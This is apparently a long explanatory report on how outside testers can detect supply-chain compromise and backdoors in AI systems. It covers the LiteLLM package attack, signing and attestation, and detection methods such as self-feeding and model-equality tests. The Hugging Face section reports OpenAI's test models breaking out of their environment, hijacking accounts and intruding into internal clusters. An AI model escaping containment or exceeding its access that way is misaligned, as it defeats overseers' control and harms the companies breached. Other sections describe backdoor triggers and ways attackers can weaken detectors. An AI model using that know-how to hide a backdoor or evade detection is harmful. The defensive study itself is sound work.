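The attack seems to have started with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used in their automated process for checking and releasing software. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the malicious uploads to an access token that leaked through a compromised version of Trivy. The attackers used the same method against telnyx, a package for a communications service. The bank might never have heard of Trivy, even if it had chosen LiteLLM carefully.

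Suppose the bank's server had installed version 1.82.8 that morning, during the test. The chatbot could have kept explaining fees and disputes correctly while the malware copied the bank's keys. The tester might have noticed only an outage. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* explains that a bug made the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed. From outside, the crash would look like an overloaded server, and the tester would probably report it as a reliability problem.

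The crashes led to the discovery, which InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) credits to Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch. No inventory or signature revealed the compromise, and a more careful attacker might have gone undetected for much longer.

PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and blocked the package after 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM puts the time at about 40 minutes, but it advises anyone who installed the package within a window of more than five hours to check their systems. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because PyPI runs the registry and breaks down the delay. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads, while InfoQ reported over 40,000. Neither figure is a count of victims, since one company's automated systems may download a package many times.

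PyPI also used the downloads to estimate how many users accept new versions automatically. The malicious versions had about 780 downloads a minute, compared with roughly 1,700 a minute for LiteLLM in a normal week. PyPI concluded that 40% to 50% of installations were fetching whatever version was newest.

Once people knew about the attack, several records could show whether a particular company had installed the malware:

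- **Build logs.** These list the packages that an automated system downloaded and when. LiteLLM published scripts, contributed by users, that search the logs for the two bad versions.
- **Files on the server.** The extra file in version 1.82.8 has a distinctive name.
- **Network logs.** A connection to the attackers' address is strong evidence that the malware ran.
- **Source code history.** The attackers uploaded their packages directly to PyPI and didn't change LiteLLM's public source code. Comparing a package with the source it supposedly came from would reveal the added code.

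*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a Mozilla.ai blog post, treats this mismatch between source and package as the main lesson of the case. When LiteLLM checked its earlier releases, it computed each package's hash, searched the package for traces of the malware and compared the contents with the matching version of the source.

None of these records is available through a chatbot. A test the following week would have been even less likely to find anything. By then the bank might have installed a clean version, and the gateway would have shown an unaffected version number. The attackers could still have had working copies of the bank's keys, which is why LiteLLM told affected users to replace all their secrets as well as the package.

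### The Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

Many companies download models from Hugging Face, so an attacker who could change files there might reach all of them at once. In July 2026, intruders used a malicious dataset to get into part of its internal infrastructure, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). When Hugging Face's software processed the dataset, two weaknesses let the intruders run code on the company's machine. One was in a loader that accepts code supplied with a dataset, and the other was in how the software read a dataset's configuration. The intruders then stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

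OpenAI confirmed the following week that they were AI models it was testing. The models had also broken out of OpenAI's test environment through a supplier's software. Help Net Security's *OpenAI* (2026) describes a previously unknown flaw in that software, which stored copies of packages from public registries.

Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruders had altered any public models, datasets or hosted applications. It also checked its container images (ready-to-run software bundles) and published packages, and found them clean. Business Standard's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* summarises a later forensic report that reached a similar conclusion. The only customer content the intruders accessed was a set of answers to a cybersecurity test, stored in five datasets. So no model is known to have become unsafe because of this breach.

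These findings depend on what the investigators could examine. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no unauthorised package doesn't prove the intruders lacked permission to publish one. That's a reason to keep checking files, but it isn't evidence that anyone changed them.

Someone testing a chatbot built on a Hugging Face model would have seen the same answers before, during and after the intrusion, because as far as anyone knows the model files had not changed. But the tester would have seen much the same answers if the intruders had replaced an adapter with one that misbehaved only after a rare phrase. Telling these cases apart required Hugging Face's internal records.

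An automated system that looks for unusual activity in Hugging Face's security data raised the first alarm. Investigators then analysed a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruders had done, which credentials they had touched and which actions were decoys.

There may have been an earlier chance to notice. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher later found OpenAI's models had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts in May. The models used the accounts to send unusually formatted files to the company's servers, but researchers who reviewed the activity found no evidence that it led to a breach.

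If the bank had recorded the hashes of its model's files in June, it could download the files again in August and check whether the hashes matched. It then wouldn't have to rely entirely on Hugging Face's investigation.

### What an AI bill of materials contains

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, typically with each one's name, version, supplier, licence and dependencies. After the LiteLLM attack, a company with an accurate list could have searched it for the two bad versions. This would have been particularly helpful where another package had brought in LiteLLM as an indirect dependency. According to LiteLLM, this could happen through frameworks for building AI agents, for example. Users of those frameworks may not have known they had LiteLLM at all.

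A program can do this search because public advisories, such as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) on the LiteLLM attack, identify a package by a standard code called a package URL. Bills of materials can use the same code. The search finds only compromises that somebody has already reported, so it would have missed the LiteLLM attack during the first hour.

An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets to the list. Two formats are common:

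- **CycloneDX** comes from OWASP. It treats a model as one component among the others and can attach hashes, licences, links to related files and a model card, a structured description of the model's purpose, training, performance and limitations. Datasets can have their own entries.
- **SPDX** comes from the Linux Foundation. Its AI profile has fields for matters such as how developers trained a model, its hyperparameters (the settings they chose for training), its known limitations and its energy use. A separate dataset profile covers how people collected the data and what biases they know of. The format can also record that a particular model was trained on a particular dataset.

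For the bank's chatbot, a useful list would include the gateway, the serving software and all their packages, with exact versions and hashes. It would also include the base model, the adapter, the publisher of each and, as far as the bank knows them, the datasets used to train each. Finally, it would include the outside companies that handle requests. A tester with this list could look for known problems and ask about the gaps. The tester would still have to trust whoever wrote the list, and the server may have changed since then.

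### How complete the records are

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) measured how much of this information is available for public models. They started with 2.9 million models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. For each one, they ran an OWASP tool that collects the information on the model's page and writes a bill of materials in the CycloneDX format. They left gaps unfilled because they wanted to measure them.

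| Information | Share of records that include it |
|---|---|
| Name, version and package URL | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to a source code repository | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Hyperparameters | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description with more than placeholder text | 0.22% |

The low figure for datasets matters most for poisoning. For three models in five, the record doesn't list any training data, so a tester can't start checking where it came from. Text-generation models, the kind behind a chatbot, do slightly worse, with about 37.5% of their records listing a dataset. About one model in five has no licence, dataset or research paper on record. Less popular models may have even less documentation, but the study didn't cover them.

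Even when a model's record names a dataset, it may not identify the version the developers used. A fine-tuned model's record may also list the fine-tuning data but not the much larger dataset used to train its base model. None of the fields that Erfan and colleagues counted is a hash of the weights. The version field could partly make up for this if it identifies an exact saved state of the model's repository.

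The tool also scores each record out of 100. The average was 54.31, and all the scores were between 46.60 and 68.70. These scores make the records look better than they are. Every record got twenty points for basic items, such as a format version and serial number, which the tool writes itself. The description field was filled in for nearly every model, but only 211 descriptions were meaningful.

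Several fields, including intended use and information about training, were empty in all 97,940 records, which may overstate how much information is missing from the public pages. Publishers often describe a model's intended use on its page, so it is hard to believe that none of them did. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear. Some of the empty fields share names with fields in the SPDX AI profile, but the tool writes CycloneDX, so a format mismatch could be part of the reason. The study is good evidence of what this tool can produce from public pages, but a developer with access to its own training records could do much better.

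Many of the 269 records with the highest score belong to quantised copies of well-known models such as Llama and Qwen. Quantising a model means storing its weights less precisely to make the files smaller. This changes the files, so their hashes no longer match the original developer's. A user of such a copy has to trust the person who made it, however complete its record looks.

### Hashing and signing a model

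A hash can show that two files are the same, but not who made them. If the bank downloads a model and its hash from the same page, an attacker who controls the page can replace both. A digital signature helps because the attacker can't forge one without the publisher's private key.

Signing a model is more complicated than signing a single file, because the signature has to cover the tokenizer, configuration and code as well as the weights. OWASP says in its security guide that no standard for this exists yet and that a group at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) is working on one. The OpenSSF has since published a specification, which works like this:

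1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model's folder.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key and saves the result as a small separate file. The model's own files don't change.
4. A user who downloads the model checks the signature with the matching public key, which the publisher makes available to everyone. If the check succeeds, the holder of the private key signed this manifest.
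5. The user's software hashes the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. If someone has changed, removed or added a file, the two lists differ.

Suppose an attacker changes one line of the tokenizer's settings. The weights still match, but the hash of the settings file doesn't, so step 5 fails. The attacker could put the new hash into the manifest, but step 4 would then fail because the signature belongs to the old manifest.

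The user also needs a trustworthy way to get the public key. LiteLLM began signing its Docker images (its ready-to-run packages) after the attack. It recommends fetching the key from a specific commit (a saved version of its source code), because nobody can change a commit's contents without changing its identifier. Users can also fetch the key by release name, which is easier to read but relies on the company's settings to stop anyone from moving the name to different code.

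A publisher can avoid keeping a long-term private key by using Sigstore, a free signing service that the OpenSSF specification supports. The publisher logs in, receives a certificate valid for a few minutes, and signs the model. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, so the publisher can watch for signatures in its name that it didn't make.

A valid signature shows who signed the model and that the files haven't changed since, but not whether the model was already compromised. A developer who unknowingly trained on 250 poisoned documents would still sign the finished model, and every user's signature check would succeed. An attacker can also sign a malicious model under their own name or one resembling a famous company's, so users have to check the signer's identity as well as the signature. An attacker who steals the publisher's signing key can pass both checks.

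Lock files have the same limitation. A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package a program uses, and the installer rejects anything that doesn't match. If the bank had made one the day before the LiteLLM attack, its server would have kept using the older, clean version. But if a developer had updated the lock file during those two and a half hours, the new file could have contained the malicious package's hash, and a later check of the installed copy against that hash would have passed.

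PyPI therefore also recommends waiting, for example by refusing packages that are less than three days old. A three-day wait would have avoided both the LiteLLM and telnyx attacks, because PyPI blocked each within four hours. Waiting delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI suggests making an exception for those.

Another safeguard, PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, records how a package reached PyPI. If a project uses it, users can check whether a release came from the project's usual publishing process. The LiteLLM attackers bypassed that process, so a missing record could have warned users. But LiteLLM adopted the system only after the attack, and users would also have had to check for the record.

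### What attestation of the running server adds

All these checks apply to files before a server loads them. The bank could verify a signed model on Monday and have its server load a different one on Tuesday, through a mistake or an attack. Attestation addresses this by having a server's hardware produce signed evidence of what software it started. In a typical design:

1. As the server starts, each piece of software computes the hash of the next one before running it. A protected chip, or a protected part of the processor, stores the hashes where later software can't rewrite them.
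2. If the operator has set it up to do so, the server also hashes the model, adapter and configuration when it loads them.
3. Someone who wants to check the server sends it a new random number.
4. The hardware signs the hashes together with that number, using a key that it never releases.
5. The person checks the signature against the hardware manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the values they expect.

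The random number stops the operator from reusing an old report made before the software changed. The report should also include the key that secures the network connection. Otherwise, the operator could produce a report from a clean machine and use a different machine to answer questions.

Unlike a log or a component list, this evidence can come from the live server to an outside tester. The tester could learn the hash of the model loaded on the machine answering the questions and compare it with the one in the signed manifest. But this works only if the operator runs suitable hardware, includes the right files in the measurements, offers a way to request reports and says which hashes to expect.

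An attestation result can also become out of date while the server is running. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the attackers ran their code on machines that had started normally, so a report based only on the software present at startup could miss such an attack. Attestation also doesn't show whether the software it measures is safe. If the bank had rebuilt its server with a malicious version of LiteLLM and published the new hash as the expected one, the report would still have matched it.

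Some research systems apply similar methods to training. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which writes a signed bill of materials during training, with hashes of the data and model. AICert uses hardware to link a model to its training settings and the hashes of its datasets. An auditor could use such evidence to check whether the dataset a developer handed over is the one used in training.

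Attestation also covers only the machines that take part. If the bank's server can prove what it is running but sends each question to an outside vendor, the proof covers that server and not the vendor's model. The vendor would have to provide its own report, and so would any company it passes the request to.

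## Which tests from outside can partly stand in?

The bank's tester seldom has an attestation report, a component list or the training data, and has to work from the system's responses. Useful tests can still look for signs of a backdoor in a model, check single messages for triggers, or try to identify which model or software is running. Several of these tests need more access than two customer logins provide.

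### Feeding a model its own answers

Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tested a method that needs only text in and text out. They call it self-feeding, and it works like this:

1. Send the model an ordinary message, such as "Tell me a joke".
2. Send the model's answer back as the next message, in a new conversation with no memory of the last one.
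3. Repeat this for up to ten steps, and stop if an answer contains the sign of an attack.
4. Start again from another ordinary message, using 20 in total.

The whole test takes at most 200 queries. Hasan and Hossain planted backdoors in six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, then ran the test on the backdoored versions and the clean originals.

| What they counted | Backdoored, flagged | Clean, flagged |
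|---|---|---|
| Chains of messages | 23 of 120 | 2 of 120 |
| Models with at least one flagged chain | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The paper reports that the method detects 83.3% of backdoored models and has a false-positive rate of 0.17%, but the first figure is a percentage of models and the second is a percentage of single answers. A client has to accept or reject a whole model, so both rates should be calculated per model. On that basis, the method caught five of six backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of six clean ones. With only six clean models, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from under 1% to about 64%.

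Both false alarms came from the clean Llama-3.2. In one, the model had listed surveillance cameras among the uses of image recognition. The backdoored Llama-3.2 set off only one alarm, so a tester comparing the two would have more reason to suspect the clean one. Stopping every chain after four steps removes both false alarms, still catches five models and needs only 80 queries. However, Hasan and Hossain calculated this from the same results, so it should be checked on new models.

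The loop seems to work because it puts the model's output where a user's message normally goes, and the model then starts writing like a user. In one chain that began with "What is Python?", the backdoored Mistral model was writing "i need the database credentials with full access" by the eighth step, and this set off the backdoor at the ninth. The AuditBench agent used the same tendency when it made models write users' messages. Repeating a message without the loop did much worse, working for only one of the 120 pairs of message and model. That message was about lost credentials, which is close to the wording of the triggers.

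The models in this experiment resemble ones that companies use, since they come from well-known open families and companies often fine-tune such models with adapters. The backdoors are much less realistic, because 1,600 of the 2,000 training examples contained one. When 80% of the user messages in training are triggers, a model that imitates a user is very likely to write one. Hasan and Hossain put the share of backdoored examples in realistic attacks at 1% to 3%, and they acknowledge that self-feeding could work much less well at that level.

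The triggers were requests like "show my login credentials", and the planted answer was the name of a type of attack, which a keyword search can spot. The bank's wrong deadline contains no such keyword. For the test to catch it, the chain would have to reach one particular shop and then a disputed payment, and the checker would have to know the right deadline. The app would also add the bank's system prompt at every step, which would probably keep bringing the conversation back to banking. Anything this test flags deserves investigation, but finding nothing is very weak evidence that the model is clean.

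Two other detectors have better published results and need more from the tester. Hasan and Hossain summarise both:

- **BAIT** searches for the planted reply instead of the trigger. It starts from each token in the vocabulary and keeps adding tokens that the model considers likely across many harmless prompts. A backdoor ties the words of its reply closely together, so the reply can emerge without the trigger. On 153 models, BAIT's average AUROC was 98%. It needs the model's token probabilities, which a chat window doesn't show. An attacker can also weaken it by scattering parts of the planted reply through harmless training answers.
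- **ICLScan** relies on the observation, also behind BackFlush, that a backdoored model picks up another backdoor easily. The tester writes a prompt full of worked examples. Most show correct behaviour, but a few pair a made-up trigger with the suspected bad behaviour. A clean model tends to follow the majority, while a backdoored one often copies the few. Precision and recall were close to 100% with 10 to 20 queries. However, the tester must already know what kind of bad output the attacker planted, and the method fails if that output varies.

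The bank's tester could try ICLScan through an ordinary chat, but would first have to guess that the backdoor concerns deadlines.

### Judging one message at a time

A detector can also check whether a single message contains a trigger. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) presents a detector of this kind for classifiers built on language models. The bank might use such a classifier to sort incoming messages into lost cards, disputes and praise.

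The audit asks the classifier for a label and a short explanation. An honest explanation usually repeats some of the message. When a trigger forces the label, the explanation often has little to do with what the customer wrote. Liu and Zou measure this with a score:

D = 1 − max(G₁, G₂)

G₁ is the share of the explanation's content words that also appear in the message. G₂ compares the explanation with the most similar clause of the message and gives rarer words more weight. Suppose a customer writes "My card was stolen in Leeds" and the explanation is "customer reports stolen card". Two of the explanation's four content words appear in the message, so G₁ is 0.5, and D is 0.5 if G₂ is no higher. If a trigger makes the classifier choose "praise" and explain that the customer is delighted with the service, no content words match, so D is 1.

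To set the alarm threshold, the defender runs 256 clean messages through the classifier and, for each label, picks the score that only 5% of them exceed. Liu and Zou tested the audit on two models with 7 billion parameters, using five datasets and four common kinds of attack. Without the audit, the triggers worked at least 98.7% of the time. With it, fewer than 2% of triggered messages received the attacker's label and passed the audit on four of the datasets. On the fifth, which sorts news stories by topic, about 1% did so with the Mistral model, but with Qwen the figure ranged from 1.2% to 50.3% depending on the attack. The audit wrongly rejected at most 3.7% of clean messages.

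These attackers had trained only the label. Liu and Zou trained the Qwen news classifier to give a plausible explanation as well, and 69% to 92% of attacks got through even at a 10% false positive rate. In a longer audit, the tester asks the classifier for exact quotations, then checks whether it gives the same label to the quotations alone and to the message without them. This audit reduced the share of attacks getting through to 46% to 63%. A detector that misses about half the attacks can help decide which messages a person should review, but it can't block attacks by itself.

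Earlier methods look for other signs:

- **ONION** removes each word in turn and uses a separate language model to check whether the sentence becomes more natural. A stray "cf" stands out, but a shop's name in a complaint about that shop does not. According to Hasan and Hossain's summary, it reduced attack success by more than 40% on average in its original tests, at a cost of about 1% in accuracy. It fails against triggers made of grammar or word replacements.
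- **BBCaL** changes the message step by step and watches whether the classifier keeps giving the same label. It needs only the labels.
- **Chain-of-Scrutiny** asks the model to reason aloud and checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. Hasan and Hossain report that it catches 79% to 95% of attacks, but that its false-positive rate reaches 60% on mathematics questions.
- **BEAT** is for backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests. It attaches the incoming message to a harmful question and checks whether the model becomes less likely to refuse. A wrong deadline involves no refusal, so BEAT has nothing to measure there.

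When Liu and Zou compared their audit with ONION and BBCaL at a 5% false positive rate, ONION often missed more than 70% of attacks, and BBCaL often missed nearly all of them. The comparison puts BBCaL at a disadvantage because its scores often tied exactly at the cutoff, so it rejected almost no inputs, clean or triggered.

These detectors can catch a trigger when someone uses it, but they can't certify a model beforehand because they check only messages people have sent.

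The bank itself has more to gain from running such a detector on live traffic. An attacker eventually has to send the trigger, which creates a chance to detect it. This partly solves the problem that testers can't guess what to send. But the bank would have to spend time reviewing false alarms. At a 5% false positive rate, 200,000 conversations a month would produce about 10,000 of them.

### Is the API serving the model it names?

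A tester who can't look inside a model may still be able to check which model it is. This matters for supply-chain compromise because a vendor, a reseller or an intruder could replace the model without changing its name.

Asking a model to identify itself is easy but unreliable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open models about their identity. The models named their family and developer, but answered questions about their size or quantisation correctly less than 5% of the time. A system prompt telling the models they were Llama, made by Meta, often changed their answers.

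Comparing behaviour works better. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a statistical one: could these two sets of answers have come from the same source? The tester sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the API and to a reference model, such as a copy of the published weights. For any two answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions where they have the same character or token. It then calculates

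difference = A + B − 2C,

where A is the average count for two reference answers, B is the average for two API answers, and C is the average for one of each. If both sets come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the difference close to zero. If answers within each set agree in 12 positions on average, but answers from different sets agree in only 9, the difference is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

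To judge whether a difference of 6 is large, a program can mix all the answers, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate the difference, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a difference at least as large as the real one, the test flags the API.

The test's power is the share of trials in which it flags a model that is different. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, its median power was 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. It flagged completely different models every time, and closely related Llama models about 75% of the time. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This is encouraging for testers, because an attacker's careless fine-tuning may also change a model's answers to unrelated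 questions.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) for four Llama models. They flagged 11 as different from Meta's weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

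Cai and colleagues got much weaker results with the same kind of test. On smaller models, it detected 8-bit quantisation less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5% of the time, which false alarms alone would produce. Quantisation was easier to detect in larger models, but the detection rate again fell to about 5% when the quantised version supplied only 20% of the answers. Gao and colleagues averaged over small and large models and included watermarks, which may explain part of the gap.

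### A small example

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses shorter answers. When asked to choose at random, language models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. A tester could ask a trusted reference and the API 100 times each for a random choice of blue, green or red, then compare the answers.

| Answer | Reference | API | Expected from each if they are the same |
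|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Green | 30 | 35 | 32.5 |
| Red | 10 | 25 | 17.5 |

The last column is the average of the two counts. The chi-squared statistic adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over all six counts:

χ² = 2 × 10²/50 + 2 × 2.5²/32.5 + 2 × 7.5²/17.5 ≈ 4.0 + 0.4 + 6.4 = 10.8.

With three possible answers, the chance of two identical sources producing a value this high (the p-value) is e^(−10.8/2), or about 0.45%.

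Miao and colleagues ask five such questions and combine the five p-values with

T = average of tan[π(½ − p)], combined p = ½ − arctan(T)/π.

The formula gives small p-values much more weight than large ones, so one revealing question can produce a significant combined result even if the other four are useless. If those four each gave a p-value of 50%, the combined value would be about 2.2%, under the usual 5% limit.

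The test was tried on 16 current models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Each audit asked five questions 50 times each, for a total of 250 requests. For the four models in the cost analysis, audits reached the right decision more than 99.5% of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents each, after a one-off 5,000 requests to the reference. That success rate is an average over 15 substitute models and one honest case, so a test that caught every substitute could wrongly fail up to 8% of honest endpoints and still average 99.5%. The test is designed to keep that false-alarm rate at 5%.

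The same answers can help identify an unknown model. The tester compares them with reference answers from a list of candidate models and picks the candidate that makes the observed answers most likely. In simulations, this method identified the right model 98% of the time with five answers per question and 99.9% with ten. But the simulations drew their answers from the same stored records that the method used for matching, so real systems will be harder to identify. If the true model isn't on the list, the method still selects the closest candidate.

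### When the right model looks wrong

A system prompt can produce a larger difference than a swapped model. Suppose the API in the example serves the right model, but the operator has instructed it to choose evenly. It might then answer blue 34 times and green and red 33 times each. Compared with the same reference, χ² is about 19.6 and the p-value about 0.005%, which is far stronger evidence of a difference than before.

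Miao and colleagues measured this by changing the settings of four models but not the models themselves. After minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter limit on answers, the test flagged Claude Sonnet 5.5 in up to 31% of audits. After moderate changes, such as asking for lowercase or structured answers, it flagged DeepSeek Flash in 99% to 100% of audits. After larger changes, including giving the model a persona, it flagged GPT-6 Sol in every audit.

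*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* presents another audit, IRIS, and claims that it can tell a swapped model from an honest change of settings. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives these rates:

| What changed | Flagged |
|---|---|
| A different base model | 78% |
| Same model, slightly different temperature | 8% |
| Same model, much higher temperature | 30% |
| Same model, temperature set to zero | 60% |
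| Same model, different reasoning effort | 61% |

Temperature controls how random a model's choices are, and reasoning effort controls how much it works through a problem before answering. The claim holds for small changes in temperature but not for changes in reasoning effort, where the rate for an honest change is not far below the rate for a real swap.

The test may also miss quantisation. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell original models from their 8-bit versions, but they were right only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The same kind of classifier was about 98% accurate at telling entirely different models apart. A miss may also have occurred in Gao and colleagues' audit, where Together AI's endpoints passed even though the company had disclosed that it used quantisation. However, the disclosure may not have covered the endpoints tested.

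Requiring identical answers would be too strict a test. Cai and colleagues turned off random sampling and sent 100 prompts to several API services and to their own copies of the same models. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and serving software. Comparing token probabilities is more sensitive and can reveal many cases of quantisation, but the provider has to return the probabilities and the tester needs a copy of the model.

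A vendor update that changes the answers will also fail the test. As Miao and colleagues acknowledge, a purely black-box comparison can't distinguish a substitute model from an added search tool, a hidden prompt or some other change in how the provider serves the model. The bank's chatbot has a system prompt and a retrieval corpus, so comparing it with a reference model that has neither would almost certainly show a difference. For a meaningful comparison, a tester would need to connect directly to the model, without the bank's additions.

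A more serious problem is that a backdoored model also passes if it answers the tester's prompts normally. The models that Hughes and colleagues trained to stay close to the original would be especially hard to catch this way. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

### Has anything changed since last time?

Gao and colleagues point out that the reference can be the same API at an earlier date. The tester doesn't need a trusted copy of the model for this, so it works for a closed model and even for the bank's whole chatbot:

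1. Choose a fixed set of prompts and record many answers to each.
2. Send the same prompts with the same settings every week.
3. Compare the new answers with the recorded ones, using either of the tests above.
4. When they differ, ask the operator what changed that week.

A penetration test may last only two weeks, so the tester would normally leave the prompts and the first set of answers with the bank. The prompts should avoid subjects where the right answer changes, such as interest rates. If the bank edits a help document, a change in answers about that document is harmless.

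Repeating the test also produces more false alarms. At a 5% significance level, 52 weekly tests have a 93% chance of raising at least one alarm in a year when nothing has changed. At 1%, the chance is 41%. The bank can reduce false alarms by repeating any failed test with fresh answers before it investigates.

If a model's answers differ from those recorded earlier for the same prompts, something has changed, but the comparison doesn't identify what. Matching answers show only that responses to these prompts stayed much the same. If the model already had a backdoor when the first answers were recorded, later answers will still match, because the recording captured the backdoored model's normal behaviour. The test would also have missed the LiteLLM malware, which stole keys without changing the answers.

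### Version clues

Some software reveals its own name and version. A tester can look in three places:

- **Headers.** A server attaches these lines of technical information to each response. They sometimes name the server software or the gateway.
- **Errors.** A badly formed request may produce a message that includes a package name, a file path or a version.
- **Client files.** The browser downloads the website's code, and a tester can unpack the mobile app. Both often contain the names and versions of the packages inside them.

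The tester then looks up each name and version in public lists of known vulnerabilities. If a header had named LiteLLM 1.82.8 in March 2026, the bank would have had an emergency. More often, the tester finds a package that is two years out of date and has a published flaw. This is ordinary penetration testing, and one of the few ways to find a real supply-chain weakness with only a login.

Nobody seems to have measured how often such clues reveal a compromised AI system, and the rate would depend mostly on how much the operator hides. False alarms are common because a supplier may fix a flaw in an old version without changing the version number. Client files describe the app on the customer's phone, which may have little in common with the software on the server. If the tester finds no clues, or only safe version numbers, the server could still be running compromised software.

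### Examining a copy of the base model

Identifying the base model can make the strongest indirect test possible. If it is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the weights, the tester can get a copy and examine it with full access, without needing anything from the bank.

The bank's documentation may name the model. If not, the tester can combine several clues. Asking the model may reveal its family. If the API reports how many tokens each message used, the tester can run the same messages through the tokenizers of likely models and rule out those with different counts. Miao and colleagues' questions can narrow the list further, though the bank's system prompt will distort the answers. None of these clues is conclusive, but several that agree are good evidence.

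With the copy on their own machine, the tester can:

- check the publisher's signature and the public record of the model's training data;
- search the model's folder for hidden commands and unexpected code;
- run scanners that need the weights, such as Microsoft's;
- send millions of queries without slowing down the bank's service or paying a vendor for each one.

The results can also improve the test of the live system. If a scanner returns ten suspicious phrases, the tester can try each one 20 times on the bank's chatbot, which takes only 200 messages. A trigger found in the copy that also works on the chatbot would be much stronger evidence than an odd answer alone. Backdoors can survive later training, so this is worth trying even if the bank has fine-tuned the model.

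If the scan finds nothing, that result applies only to the files the tester downloaded. The bank may have fine-tuned the model on poisoned support conversations or added a compromised adapter, and neither would appear in the public copy. It may also have downloaded a quantised version from a stranger, or someone may have replaced the files on its server. Only a hash from that server, or attestation, could show that the bank's copy matches the tester's. The scanner can also miss a backdoor in the files it examines, especially one without a trigger phrase.

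This route also doesn't work for closed models such as GPT-6 or Claude, because people outside the developer normally can't download the weights. A tester who identifies such a model can learn which vendor to question, but has no copy to examine.

The table compares the main options. The rates come from different experiments with different attacks, so a higher rate in one row doesn't mean that test is better.

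| Test | Access it needs | Measured detection | False positives | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-feeding (Hasan and Hossain) | Text in and out; a way to recognise bad answers | 5 of 6 models, with 80% of the training data poisoned | 1 of 6 clean models | Realistic amounts of poison; subtle bad answers |
| BAIT | Token probabilities | AUROC of 98% on 153 models | Depends on the threshold | Attackers who prepare for it |
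| ICLScan | Text in and out; knowledge of the planted behaviour | Nearly 100% | Nearly none in its own evaluation | Any behaviour the tester didn't think of; varied outputs |
| Explanation audit (Liu and Zou) | Labels with explanations; 256 clean messages | Usually over 98% of triggered messages; about half or less if the attacker also trains the explanations | At most 3.7%; 10% in the harder test | Every message that nobody has sent yet |
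| ONION | The message and a separate language model | Often below 30% in Liu and Zou's comparison | Set to 5% | Triggers that fit the sentence; messages not yet sent |
| BBCaL | Labels for altered messages | Often near zero in the same comparison | Often 0%, because it rejected so little | Most triggers in that comparison; messages not yet sent |
| Model equality test (Gao and colleagues) | API answers, a reference model and matching settings | Median of 77.4% for quantised or watermarked models; near 5% in some of Cai and colleagues' tests | Set to 5% in simulations | Backdoors that stay inactive on the test prompts; mild quantisation; occasional substitution |
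| Simple-choice test (Miao and colleagues) | As above, with 250 requests to the API | Over 99.5% correct decisions for four models | Designed for 5%; up to 100% if the system prompt differs | The same backdoors; providers that recognise the questions |
| Repeated fixed prompts | Any login, over several weeks | No separate figure | Set by the tester, but adds up over time | Anything already present at the start; changes that don't affect the answers |
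| Version clues | Responses and client files | Not measured | Not measured; suppliers can fix flaws without a new version number | Hidden packages; altered files with a normal version number |
| Offline examination of the base model | The model's identity and downloadable weights | Depends on the scanner; 36 of 41 for Microsoft's on fixed replies | None of 13 clean models in the same evaluation | Later fine-tuning, adapters and the copy on the server |

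## What can a login show about the routes by which data gets in?

A login lets the tester put data into the system, as any customer can, and see where it comes out. This mainly helps the tester find out whether someone could poison the system now. The tester can't use it to find out whether someone poisoned the model before the bank deployed it.

### What a user can reach

Data commonly gets in by five routes, though few applications have all of them. One is persistent memory, the notes an assistant saves about a user and reads in later conversations.

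| Route | What a user can do | What it can change | When the effect could appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and corrections | Approve, reject or correct an answer | The weights, if the operator trains on feedback | After the next training run |
| Fine-tuning uploads | Supply training examples | The weights of a custom model | When the training job finishes |
| Retrieval corpus | Upload a file, edit a wiki page or comment on a support ticket | The model's input | Once the application has indexed the text |
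| Persistent memory | Tell the assistant something, or give it a document to read | The model's input in later conversations | In the next conversation |
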